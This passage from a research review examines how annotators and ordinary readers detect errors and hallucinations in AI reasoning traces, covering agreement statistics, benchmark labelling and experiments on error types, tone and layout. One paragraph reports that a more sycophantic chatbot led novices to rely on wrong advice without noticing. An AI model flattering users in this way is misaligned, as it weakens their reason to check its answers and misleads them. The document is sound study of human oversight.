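$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled together. For A and B, these are 0.10 and about 0.131, which gives an alpha of 0.24. Alpha is useful in practice because it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. Fleiss' kappa, another related measure, also allows more than two annotators.

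In real data, percent agreement and kappa can diverge. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), two people judged whether computer-using agents had completed their tasks. They agreed on 98.6% of cases for one agent, with a kappa of 0.86, and on 97.7% for another, with a kappa of 0.88, so the agent with the higher percent agreement had the lower kappa. In *RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents whose tools fail silently, all three annotators gave the same result label in 80 of 100 cases, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.477.

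When one label dominates, a few disagreements are enough to lower kappa, so a low kappa does not prove that the annotators were careless. A percentage alone is not very informative. The annotators in *PHANTOM RECALL* agreed on 89% to 93% of labels, depending on the pair, but A and B show that 90% agreement can go with a kappa of 0.23 or 0.80. The most informative report would give the percentage, the kappa and the number of steps each person flagged.

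Agreement also depends heavily on what annotators are asked to judge. Tyen and colleagues obtained alphas between 0.979 and 0.998 from annotators with no special expertise, but they had chosen tasks in which mistakes are likely to be unambiguous. In *How2Everything* (2026), which covers written how-to procedures rather than reasoning traces, annotators looked for critical failures, such as a procedure that says to cut a board into five equal pieces and later refers to the largest piece. When the researchers required agreement on where the first failure was, and not only on whether there was one, alpha dropped to 0.307, so they used the yes-or-no label instead.

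### Harder problems

ProcessBench shows what happens to agreement as mathematics gets harder. Three experts labelled each solution first. If they didn't all agree, the team added a fourth and then a fifth, until three gave the same answer. These are the shares of solutions on which the first three were unanimous:

| Source of problems | Flawed solutions | Sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
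| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Part of the gap between the columns arises because annotators agree on a flawed solution only if they choose the same step out of several, while there is only one way to call a solution sound. Harder problems had longer solutions, with more steps to choose from, but this doesn't easily explain the whole fall in agreement from top to bottom, because agreement on sound solutions fell too.

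These figures also overstate agreement, because they cover only the solutions that stayed in the set. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions, nearly all because no three of the five experts agreed. Across all the solutions that remained, the first three experts were unanimous on about 66%. That is somewhat under half of all the solutions checked, even though the experts had doctoral-level training, had passed an entrance test and could consult a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues added the reference solutions after annotators reported hesitating when they were unsure how to solve the problem themselves.

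Step labels are more necessary for harder problems, which are also harder to label. Among solutions with a correct final answer, experts found a flawed step in 3.5% for GSM8K and 51.8% for the harder Omni-MATH.

Effort also rises steeply. In Hard2Verify, grading one solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took another 63, with a maximum of four hours. At about nine steps per solution, that is roughly 16 minutes per step. The annotators had official solutions for comparison and could use the internet, Python, mathematical software and language models. Every solution went through an initial grading and three rounds of review, in which reviewers resolved disagreements. This probably improved the labels, but the finished labels don't show how often a reviewer overruled the first annotator. Letting annotators use language models is also a little awkward, because the dataset is meant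 to test how well such models find errors.

DeltaBench includes 154 traces on physics, chemistry and biology and 373 on programming. The newest evidence on agreement comes from records of agents' work, which can be very long. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), two or more people labelled each of 294 such records by choosing the step at which the failure began. The median distance between two people's choices was five steps. At least a quarter of the pairs chose the same step, but another quarter were 46 or more steps apart. The annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* agreed closely on the critical step in τ²-Bench, a set of agent tasks, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, the three annotators each chose a different step in some cases.

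Both ProcessBench and *LongRCA Bench* leave out cases that annotators could not resolve. This is reasonable for a test that needs an answer key, but it means a checker's score applies only to errors that experts can agree on.

### Traces that annotators wrongly pass

*Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses human mistakes to collect examples of reasoning hallucination, its term for a coherent and persuasive trace that leads to a wrong conclusion. The dataset, ReTruthQA, has 2,144 traces on mathematics, science and questions that require combining several facts.

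A program first tested each trace by restarting it from different points. A trace counted as a candidate only if more than 90% of 16 continuations failed from some step onwards. GPT-4o mini then removed traces with plainly illogical reasoning. For borderline cases, two annotators with at least an undergraduate background in computer science judged whether the reasoning was valid. They had three minutes for a multi-fact question, five for mathematics and eight for science. If they found no error in time, the trace passed. A trace that passed but turned out to be wrong was labelled "hallucination".

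The annotators therefore judge whether a trace is convincing, while a separate check of the answer determines whether it is correct. This is a good way to collect deceptive examples, but it can't show how often people catch errors, because the collection excludes any error the annotators caught.

The time limits also weaken the claim that these traces "genuinely mislead users". Sun and colleagues give typical trace lengths of 2,000 to 3,000 words and reading speeds of 200 to 300 words a minute, so even a fast reader needs nearly seven minutes for the shortest typical trace. Annotators would run out of time on most mathematics and multi-fact traces before reaching the end, so they may have passed a trace only because they hadn't reached the error. The science questions come from GPQA, which experts wrote at doctoral level, so annotators may have passed those traces because they lacked specialist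 knowledge.

### Auditing labels that a model made

Human labelling is too slow for the largest datasets. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label more than 200,000 steps. For each step, the model recorded whether the step introduced an error and whether the reasoning up to that point had gone wrong overall. Human annotators working at Hard2Verify's pace would have needed about 55,000 hours, though the questions, unlike Hard2Verify's, don't call for olympiad proofs.

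Lu and colleagues told Claude in advance whether each final answer was right. They required traces with a correct answer to end in a sound state and traces with a wrong answer to end in an unsound one. They discarded traces that broke this rule, along with some that changed state without a reason. Experts then reviewed 5% of the remaining traces and agreed with the labels more than 96% of the time. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model achieves "human-level reliability".

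The 96% figure has a bigger problem than skewed labels. Between 13.7% and 38.8% of steps contained an error, depending on which model wrote the traces. If the 96% refers to single steps, and the experts flagged errors about as often as Claude did, kappa would be between 0.83 and 0.92, which is high. Even so, 4% of 200,000 steps is 8,000 disputed labels, and these could be concentrated among the roughly 40,000 steps marked as hallucinated.

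A more serious objection is that the audit covers only traces that passed the filter, and the filter relies on a doubtful rule. The rule implies that the Hubble trace must end in a sound state, even though it reaches 35 only because its two errors cancel out. Lu and colleagues treat such recoveries as a logical paradox, but Zheng and colleagues found flawed steps behind many correct answers.

The experts were also looking for false positives and false negatives among Claude's labels, so they were reviewing its judgements rather than labelling from scratch. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) warns that accepting or rejecting a model's labels anchors the reviewer to the model's decisions. In that study, a reviewer labelled everything first, then saw the model's justification only where the two differed. This kept the model's decisions from influencing the first set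 of labels. The second pass can only increase agreement between the reviewer and the model, and mistakes that both made are not rechecked.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026) used both kinds of check on an AI agent's classifications of errors made during data analysis. People classified 200 of these errors without seeing the agent's label. For another 200, they saw the label and the evidence for it, and judged whether the label was appropriate. It is still hard to isolate anchoring, because the second sample deliberately included borderline cases and the evidence may help people see something they would otherwise miss.

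Annotators do not simply accept what a program flags. In *ARBOR* (2026), a program flagged suspect steps in long traces, and annotators confirmed 110 of the 176 on which they reached a decision. When judging whether a model had abandoned a promising line of reasoning, they initially left 11 cases undecided. After seeing the program's check, they settled nine of these and agreed with it in seven. The cases are few, and no comparison group took a second look without the check, so it is hard to tell whether the check informed the annotators or swayed them.

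*RITE* has a better safeguard against anchoring, because its annotators committed to their labels before seeing the automatic label and its rationale. The main agreement figures come from that blind stage. On whether the agent had noticed the tool's error, the annotators' majority label matched the automatic one in 87 of 100 cases, with a kappa of 0.74. Researchers could test for anchoring more directly by adding some deliberately wrong labels to an audit and counting how many the auditors accept.

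## Which errors readers catch and which they miss

The annotators for ProcessBench and Hard2Verify had mathematical training, reference solutions and, in some cases, hours to spend on one solution. Most people who read a model's reasoning have none of these. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested what such readers notice by showing each of 800 paid online workers a single reasoning trace and asking whether it contained a factual or logical error.

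Each trace discussed an image and a short description of a social situation, and ended with a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote the original traces. After checking that these were sound, Park and colleagues left some of them clean and altered the others in one of three ways:

- **Omission:** They removed a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap.
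- **Contradiction:** They rewrote a sentence to negate its main claim, so that it conflicted with the rest of the trace.
- **Hallucination:** They added a plausible detail that neither the image nor the description supported.

Readers also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the model to make similar judgements:

| Trace | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
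|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The false-alarm rate is 15.5%, and the three figures below it are detection rates. These are probably a little too high, because readers answered only yes or no. Someone who objected to a sound sentence and overlooked the inserted error still counts as having detected it. Suppose that readers make such mistaken objections to flawed traces as often as to clean ones, whether or not they notice the real error. If *D* is the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share of readers who noticed the real error is then

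$$\frac{D - F}{1 - F}$$

This gives about 28% for omissions, 60% for hallucinations and 63% for contradictions.

### Missing steps

Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and a hallucination by checking a detail against the image. To notice an omission, they have to work out what the argument needs and then see that it is missing. Park and colleagues add that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. If so, the low detection rate for omissions partly reflects a reasonable judgement about what a trace can leave out.

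Experts show a similar but smaller difference. Experts in *EduPanel* (2026) reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. They caught 51% of the false positives, where the system reported something that wasn't there, and 40% of the false negatives, where it missed something that was. They also objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

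Models also miss omissions more often than contradictions. When Park and colleagues gave six models the same general question as the readers, the models caught 30% to 68% of omissions and 70% to 94% of contradictions. A judging model found 31% of omissions with the general question and 79% when the prompt defined the three error types, with false alarms at 20% both times. Telling it to look specifically for a missing premise raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. The human readers got only the general question, so they might also have done better with a definition of an omission.

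Omissions may also be the most common error in unaltered traces. Park and colleagues collected explanations from the same six models and had GPT-5.2 label the errors. Omissions were the most frequent error for every model, at roughly 56% to 68% of "profiled chains". This is worrying because readers would then be worst at finding the error they meet most often.

The ranking is plausible, but the amount of error is very uncertain. In a separate check, the judge found an error of any kind in only 23% of traces written by GPT-5.2. This is hard to reconcile with the higher figures unless they are shares of the errors found rather than of all traces. The judge also flags 20% of clean traces, so false alarms could account for most of the 23%. However, two people who reviewed a sample of the judge's labels agreed with 92% of them.

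Contradictions can be hard to catch too. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 AI answers to questions from a critical-thinking test. In seven of these, the experimenters had made the conclusion wrong but left the steps before it intact, so the steps led to a different answer. The estimated chance that a participant rejected such an answer was 25% for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. With only seven wrong answers across three lengths, the differences between lengths could easily come from the particular questions. All three rates are below the 69% for contradictions in the moral scenarios.

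### Agreement with the verdict

Each moral scenario came in two versions. In one, the model's verdict matched the label in the benchmark that supplied the scenarios, and in the other it was the opposite. Readers mostly shared the benchmark's view: their average agreement with clean traces was 5.86 for matching verdicts and 2.54 for opposite ones. The verdict had a large effect on how many of them reported an error:

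| Trace | Verdict matches the label | Verdict opposes the label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

Readers missed about half of the hallucinations when the verdict was one that most people accept. When the answer looks right, as in the Hubble trace whose two errors cancel out, readers have little reason to recheck the steps.

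Readers who dislike a verdict seem to become more ready to say that something is wrong, but not much better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. When the verdict was unpopular, reports of errors rose by 27 percentage points for traces with hallucinations, but also by 23 points for clean traces. The gap between detection and false alarms therefore hardly changed for hallucinations, from 47 points to 51, and it narrowed for omissions, from 27 points to 21. Some of the false alarms may be fair, since a person who rejects a moral conclusion can reasonably suspect the argument for it.

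Park and colleagues rely more on correlations. Among readers of flawed traces, those who missed the error reported average agreement of 4.08 and trust of 3.12, almost the same as readers of clean traces. Those who reported an error averaged 3.30 and 1.99. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this difference doesn't show that agreement reduces attention. Readers answered the question about errors first, so finding an error may have lowered their agreement. The comparison between verdicts is stronger evidence because the experimenters chose the verdict, although an argument for an unpopular verdict may also be less convincing in itself.

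Contradictions and hallucinations each lowered average trust by about a point on the seven-point scale, so the abstract goes too far in saying that users often equate trust with agreement "regardless of flaws in the model's reasoning". The claim fits omissions better. In the main results, 27.5% of people who read a trace with an omission missed it and still reported high agreement or trust. An appendix gives the same measure as 42% for matching verdicts and 35% for opposite ones. The two sets of figures don't agree, but both show a much higher rate for omissions than for the other errors.

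If disagreement prompts people to look for errors, a chatbot that flatters their opinions takes away a reason to check. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. They relied on wrong or irrelevant advice more often with the more sycophantic one, and 71% said they noticed no difference between them.

### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the traces, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in hedged versions and "definitely" and "it is evident that" in confident ones. Readers reported errors in 50.4% of hedged traces, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Their agreement and trust hardly changed. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes readers scrutinize traces less, particularly for omissions.

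The paper presents these tone figures as averages over the three error types, but the detection rates for those types average 58%, well above all three tone figures. Including clean traces lowers the average to 48%, which fits much better. If the tone figures include clean traces, part of the drop may be fewer false alarms, and some readers may have been right to be reassured. The 95% confidence intervals for hedged and confident wording also overlap slightly, although the statistical model finds a significant effect of confident wording. The evidence supports a modest drop in reported errors, but it is less clear how much worse readers became at finding real ones.

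The experimenters assigned tone at random, so readers could not use hedges to locate errors. Signals that follow the model's actual uncertainty may be more useful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw an uncertainty estimate for the whole output reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. Without any uncertainty display, participants did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on their learning were mixed.

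### From moral judgements to factual questions

A study of moral judgement can't show how well people check facts, because moral verdicts can't be looked up in a reference work. Its results on omissions and contradictions probably apply best to factual answers, since these are faults in an argument's structure. The effect of agreement should also apply when readers have a view about the answer, but someone with no idea how old Hubble is won't find either 33 or 35 suspicious.

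The detection rate for hallucinations is the least likely to carry over. Readers could compare an invented detail with the image on their screen, but nothing in the Hubble question shows that 1992 is the wrong launch year.

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment on plain factual answers, found lower rates. For each of 54 general-knowledge questions, GPT-3.5 wrote a genuine answer, one with a minor hallucination and one with a major hallucination. When the question was what colour the sun is when seen from space, the genuine answer was white, the minor hallucination was "a pale violet hue", and the major one was a brilliant neon green that space agencies had kept secret. Each of 419 people rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind, on a five-point scale. About half saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information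 about people, places or facts.

| | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Minor hallucinations detected | 25.28% | 31.76% |
| Major hallucinations detected | 48.39% | 57.39% |
| Average accuracy rating of genuine answers (1–5) | 3.98 | 4.00 |

The warning raised detection by 6 to 9 points without making people more suspicious of genuine answers. That is a better result than in the moral scenarios, where disagreement raised false alarms along with detection. But the gain was small, and people still missed more than two-thirds of minor hallucinations. The warning also did not significantly change how often people liked or shared the false answers. Nahar and colleagues describe detection without a warning as at or below chance, but it is unclear what chance means on a five-point scale with a middle option. The answers contained no separate steps to check and came from a model that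 is now very old.

People who have access to sources may not use them. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025), 177 people studied introductory statistics with a chatbot that made planted factual errors. They had an online textbook, web search and a button for reporting problems, and were offered a small bonus for reporting them. They had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Some may have noticed an error without reporting it, but interviews and surveys suggest that some learners checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, and that beginners often knew too little to see a conflict.

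People also depend heavily on how an answer looks. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of those who had experienced hallucinations named poor content quality as the main sign. A false date in a well-written trace lacks that sign, and the 58% figure reflects only hallucinations that people noticed.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, come closest to separating fabricated from misapplied knowledge. They had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The table stayed on the screen, with the rules for choosing the right figure below it. Participants caught 82% of errors in which the figure itself was wrong, for instance because digits had been confused. When the figure was real but belonged to another year or category of emissions, they caught about 77%. When they had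 to understand the rules to see that the figure didn't qualify, they caught only 31%.

Some kinds of misapplied knowledge are therefore easier to find than others. People can usually spot a figure from the wrong year when the question names the year and the source is in view. The Hubble repair date is an error of this kind if the reader has a timeline to hand. It is much harder to notice that a rule excludes an otherwise suitable fact, even when the rule is on the same screen. In one table in the study, the AI's figure was correct, but seeing this required knowing about two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. These rates come from very few tables, so they may partly reflect how confusing a particular table was.

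### How much a flag is worth

How much a reader's flag is worth depends on *p*, the share of traces that contain a hallucination. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is

$$\frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}$$

and the share of passed traces that still contain a hallucination is

$$\frac{p(1-D)}{p(1-D) + (1-p)(1-F)}$$

With the rates from the moral scenarios, *D* = 0.663 and *F* = 0.155, reading 1,000 traces would give these results:

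| | One in ten hallucinated | Half hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, flagged | 66 | 332 |
| Hallucinated, passed | 34 | 168 |
| Clean, flagged | 140 | 78 |
| Clean, passed | 760 | 422 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 81% |
| Share of passed traces still hallucinated | 4% | 29% |

If one trace in ten is hallucinated, about two flags in three are false alarms. A single reading removes a little over half of the risk, since 4% of passed traces are still flawed, compared with 10% of all traces before checking. Readers do worse with omissions. If one trace in ten had an omission and none had any other error, only 22% of flags would be right, and about 7% of passed traces would still be flawed.

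The calculation assumes that readers detect the same share of errors however rare the errors are, which is unlikely. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that labellers missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms as targets became rarer. In one experiment, they missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of cases were targets. Park's readers could not adjust in this way because each saw only one trace. People who read many traces that are mostly sound might raise fewer false alarms than the table suggests, but they would probably also miss more hallucinations.

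Adding readers doesn't always solve this. A majority vote usually reduces both misses and false alarms, but it makes misses more frequent if each person misses more than half of the errors. If three people each have a 60% chance of missing an error and judge independently, at least two of them will miss it about 65% of the time.

### Expertise and experience

People with relevant knowledge can do very well when asked directly whether an answer is correct. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed four GPT-5.1 solutions to basic physics problems to 38 engineering students who had taken or were taking a relevant course. The students accepted only 7.9% of the wrong solutions but rejected 21.1% of the right ones. The paper concludes that engineering students "do not reliably detect" hallucinated solutions,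 which fits poorly with the 92% detection rate, although that rate comes from only two wrong solutions.

The same study reports that students who used AI more often were worse at detecting hallucinations. Its detection score counts all four judgements, including those on correct solutions, and 16 of the students' 22 mistakes were rejections of correct solutions. Frequent users may therefore have been too suspicious rather than too trusting. Among the statistics learners, by contrast, those with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors.

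Primary care physicians did much worse than the engineering students, on a more realistic task. Biro and colleagues gave 20 physicians 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies, four of which contained errors, and checked whether the physicians' edits removed the errors. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average, and only one fixed all four. For each flawed draft, at least 13 of the 20 missed the errors. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

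Both the difficulty of the errors and the task may explain some of the difference. The students had to decide whether a solution was correct, while the physicians had to prepare replies for patients, which may have given them less reason to look for errors despite their expertise.

Experts can also catch errors that others have little chance of seeing. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists reviewed answers about scholarly papers, and all ten found incorrect content without being told what to look for. In one case, the model compared older and newer studies in general terms but left out the main methodological advance, an omission that only someone who understands the paper would notice. Five of the experts worried about false statements that would sound plausible to non-experts.

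Among the participants Beck and colleagues had surveyed beforehand, those with less favourable views of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Four of the seven figures that counted towards accuracy were wrong, so even someone who rejected every figure would have scored 57%. The sceptics' advantage might shrink or disappear where errors are rare.

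In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), law students who had repeatedly encountered fabricated case citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. The paper suggests that students start checking after a bad experience, but it is equally possible that students who check more find more fabrications.

### Time and fatigue

Evidence that more time improves checking is mixed. Participants in the emissions study spent an average of 55 seconds on each figure, whether or not they judged it correctly. When Beck and colleagues grouped people by total time and adjusted for other differences, slower people caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. For the moral scenarios, Park and colleagues report that excluding fast responses left detection rates stable. In the emissions study, a bonus for the most accurate 10%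 made no clear difference. Requiring people to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one made them reject fewer figures, both correct and incorrect, and accuracy barely changed.

These comparisons don't show how hurrying affects people's checking, because the experimenters didn't vary the time available. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who used AI agents described putting finishing the task ahead of understanding the output when they were short of time. They also accepted low-stakes outputs more readily, which is a sensible way to save effort if they judge the stakes correctly. However, some participants realised only later that they had stopped paying attention.

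There is even less direct evidence on fatigue. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that the heavy verification workload probably made its evaluators' judgements drift, but they were a small group from one institution. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) proposes sending fewer cases to tired reviewers, and simulates their performance with a curve that rises during warm-up and then falls as the workload builds up. The curve draws on psychological research into vigilance, but it can't show how many steps of a trace a person can read before starting to miss errors.

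## How the layout of the reasoning affects error detection

A model's reasoning can appear as paragraphs, numbered steps, lines of code or a diagram. A layout that puts each step beside its premises should make errors easier to find, but a tidy layout might also make weak reasoning look sound. Two experiments seem to conflict on the overall effect. In one, students found more errors in interactive layouts, especially a diagram, than in plain text. In the other, plain step-by-step text did better than plans, templates and other structured formats.

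### The same steps in four layouts

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 undergraduates worked solutions to school mathematics problems, each four to seven steps long. Each student judged ten solutions in a single layout, with no time limit, and named the wrong step in any solution they rejected. One of the ten was correct. The other nine each contained a planted error, one from each of the nine categories that Li and colleagues use. The layouts were:

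- **Plain text:** the problem, the steps as consecutive paragraphs, and the answer.
- **Interactive text:** the same steps one at a time, with buttons for moving forward and back.
- **Interactive code:** the steps as lines of simplified code that the student can play through.
- **Interactive graph:** a diagram in which nodes are quantities and links are the operations that connect them.

In the code layout, part of the Hubble trace would read `launch_year = 1992` and then `gap = 2025 - launch_year`. In the graph, the nodes 1992 and 2025 would each link to a third node, 33.

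| Layout | Correct judgements | Right step named | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive layouts did significantly better than plain text on the first two measures, although the results for interactive text were only just significant (p = 0.047 and 0.045). The three did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy.

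Most of the graph's advantage over plain text may come from features it shares with the other interactive layouts. All of them kept the problem in a panel beside the solution, listed its main quantities in a summary, and gave each variable its own colour, while plain text had none of these features. The interactive text has no diagram, but it still beat plain text by 7 points in accuracy and 13 in localization, compared with 12 and 19 for the graph. The experiment can't show which of the shared features mattered.

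These features help readers compare information already on the screen. If a solution uses 12 where the problem gives 10, the summary shows the right number. None of the layouts would expose the false date in the Hubble trace.

### A test in which nine answers in ten are wrong

Nine of the ten solutions were flawed, so a student who rejected all ten without reading them would have scored 90%, more than the average for any layout. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that including nine correct solutions as well would have tired the students. They could have balanced the set without tiring them by giving each student only some of the error types.

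The accuracy score therefore says little about false alarms, since only one judgement in ten concerned a sound solution. It does still show something about detection. If *D* is the detection rate and *S* is the share of students who accepted the sound solution, overall accuracy is

$$A = 0.9D + 0.1S$$

*S* must lie between 0 and 1, so the detection rate was between 70.6% and 81.7% for plain text and between 84.0% and 95.1% for the graph. These ranges don't overlap, so students with the graph caught more errors than those with plain text, regardless of how they judged the sound solution. The ranges for interactive text and code overlap with the range for plain text.

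Localization is better evidence, because being suspicious of every solution does not help a student identify the wrong step. With four to seven steps, a random guess would be right only 14% to 25% of the time. It is unclear whether the localization scores cover all flawed solutions or only those that students rejected. If they cover only rejected solutions, students with the graph named the right step in at least 72% of all flawed solutions, compared with at most 54% for students with plain text, so the graph group did better either way.

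The paper reports the same result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for accuracy, localization and time, which looks like a copying error. H measures how far groups differ when all the scores are ranked together, and three outcomes are very unlikely to give the same value to two decimal places. The result is least believable for time, because the averages differ by at most 7 seconds, individual times have a standard deviation of about 40 seconds, and no comparison between two layouts was significant. The abstract's claim that interactive layouts led to faster responses therefore has little support. The comparisons with plain text have their own values for accuracy and localization, so those findings don't depend on the repeated figure.

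The experiment also can't show which types of error the layouts help with. Each student saw one error of each type, which leaves about 31 yes-or-no judgements per layout for each type, and no difference between layouts was significant within any type. Results were better with the interactive layouts for most types, but the samples are too small to establish Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the benefits generalize across error types. It is still unclear whether a better layout helps readers notice missing steps, which they often overlook.

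### Six formats from six prompts

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared formats that differ in their wording as well as their structure. They had GPT-5 solve the same problems under six prompting methods:

- **Direct answer:** the prompt does not ask for reasoning.
- **Plain steps:** the prompt asks the model to think step by step.
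- **Several samples:** the model solves the problem several times and the most common answer wins.
- **Plan:** the model writes a plan and then carries it out.
- **Decomposition:** the model splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order.
- **Template:** the model adapts a general method taken from a store of solved problems.

The problems came from school mathematics, logic and symbolic puzzles, and questions that require combining several facts. Lim and colleagues kept only problems that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats, which left 27 of 140. They planted one error in some of the traces, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Fifty participants each judged one problem in all six formats, with errors in some of the versions.

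Plain steps had the best published scores, with 95.5% localization and 7.7% false alarms. An appendix gives the counts behind the percentages:

| Format | Flawed traces flagged | Sound traces flagged | Right step, as published | Right step, out of all flawed traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 21 of 24 (87.5%) |
| Decomposition | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 19 of 26 (73.1%) |
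| Several samples | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 30 of 46 (65.2%) |
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 15 of 26 (57.7%) |
| Plan | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 12 of 24 (50.0%) |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 12 of 27 (44.4%) |

The published localization scores leave out participants who missed the error or answered "I cannot determine". Counting every flawed trace lowers the score from 95.5% to 87.5% for plain steps, which still rank first, and from 90.5% to 73.1% for decomposition.

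The percentages are based on few false alarms, and differences this large could easily arise by chance. Participants raised five false alarms on plans and two on plain steps, out of 26 sound traces each. If the judgements are treated as independent, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.42 for this difference and about 0.24 for the difference between plain steps and decomposition. "I cannot determine" also counts as a false alarm when the trace is sound, so some of these participants may have been confused by the format without thinking they had found an error.

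The data support the claim that people locate errors better in plain steps than in plans or templates. Participants correctly named the step with the error in 21 of 24 flawed traces with plain steps and in 12 of 24 with plans (p ≈ 0.01). The evidence for a difference between plain steps and decomposition is weaker (p ≈ 0.29), so the data don't support the claim that plain steps are better than every kind of structure.

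With plans, participants nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but half the time they couldn't locate the error, possibly because a quantity mentioned in the plan can reappear when the model carries it out, so the error could seem to be in either place. None of the 12 who found the right step in a plan chose the correct error type, compared with 10 of 21 for plain steps.

Detection rates were between 92% and 96% in every format, far higher than in most of the reader experiments described earlier. The design probably helped, because someone who has seen several versions of the same problem can spot a flawed one when it differs from the others. Random ordering spreads this advantage across the formats but doesn't remove it, and ordinary users rarely have five other versions to compare.

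The results for plain steps also don't cover false facts. For the questions that combine several facts, Lim and colleagues planted errors only in the decomposition and template formats, where they could change a fact cleanly. Their tables pool the three kinds of problem, so part of the gap between formats could come from the kind of error planted, if false facts were harder to locate than wrong calculations.

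### Why the two experiments differ

Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed how it appeared on the screen. Lim and colleagues changed the prompt, which also changed the length, wording and level of detail of the reasoning. They acknowledge that some of the differences they found may come from the prompts rather than the formats. Unlike a diagram of existing steps, a plan or a set of smaller questions adds text for the reader to check.

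The two experiments also used different plain-text formats. Students in the first read consecutive paragraphs, while participants in the second saw separate, numbered steps and chose the faulty one from a list. The traces in the second experiment were also shorter, averaging just under four steps. The plain format that did best in the second experiment therefore already had some of the structure that helped students in the first. The first experiment also included missing steps and other types of error that the second left out.

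The results are compatible if separating the steps and keeping the problem visible helps readers, while extra layers of reasoning hinder them. Neither experiment tests this directly. A better test would show readers the same text and planted errors, with and without headings that mark the plan and the subproblems.

Lim and colleagues also asked participants which step mattered most and where the reasoning changed direction. Participants named a point of change in 60% of plans and 64% of templates, but they did so almost as often with plain steps (58%). The paper counted any answer other than "None" or "Not sure" as recognising the structure, even though a short linear trace may not change direction. Agreement on the most important step was low in every format (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.11 and 0.37), so seeing how a trace is organised evidently doesn't tell people which step to check.

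### Steps that stand on their own

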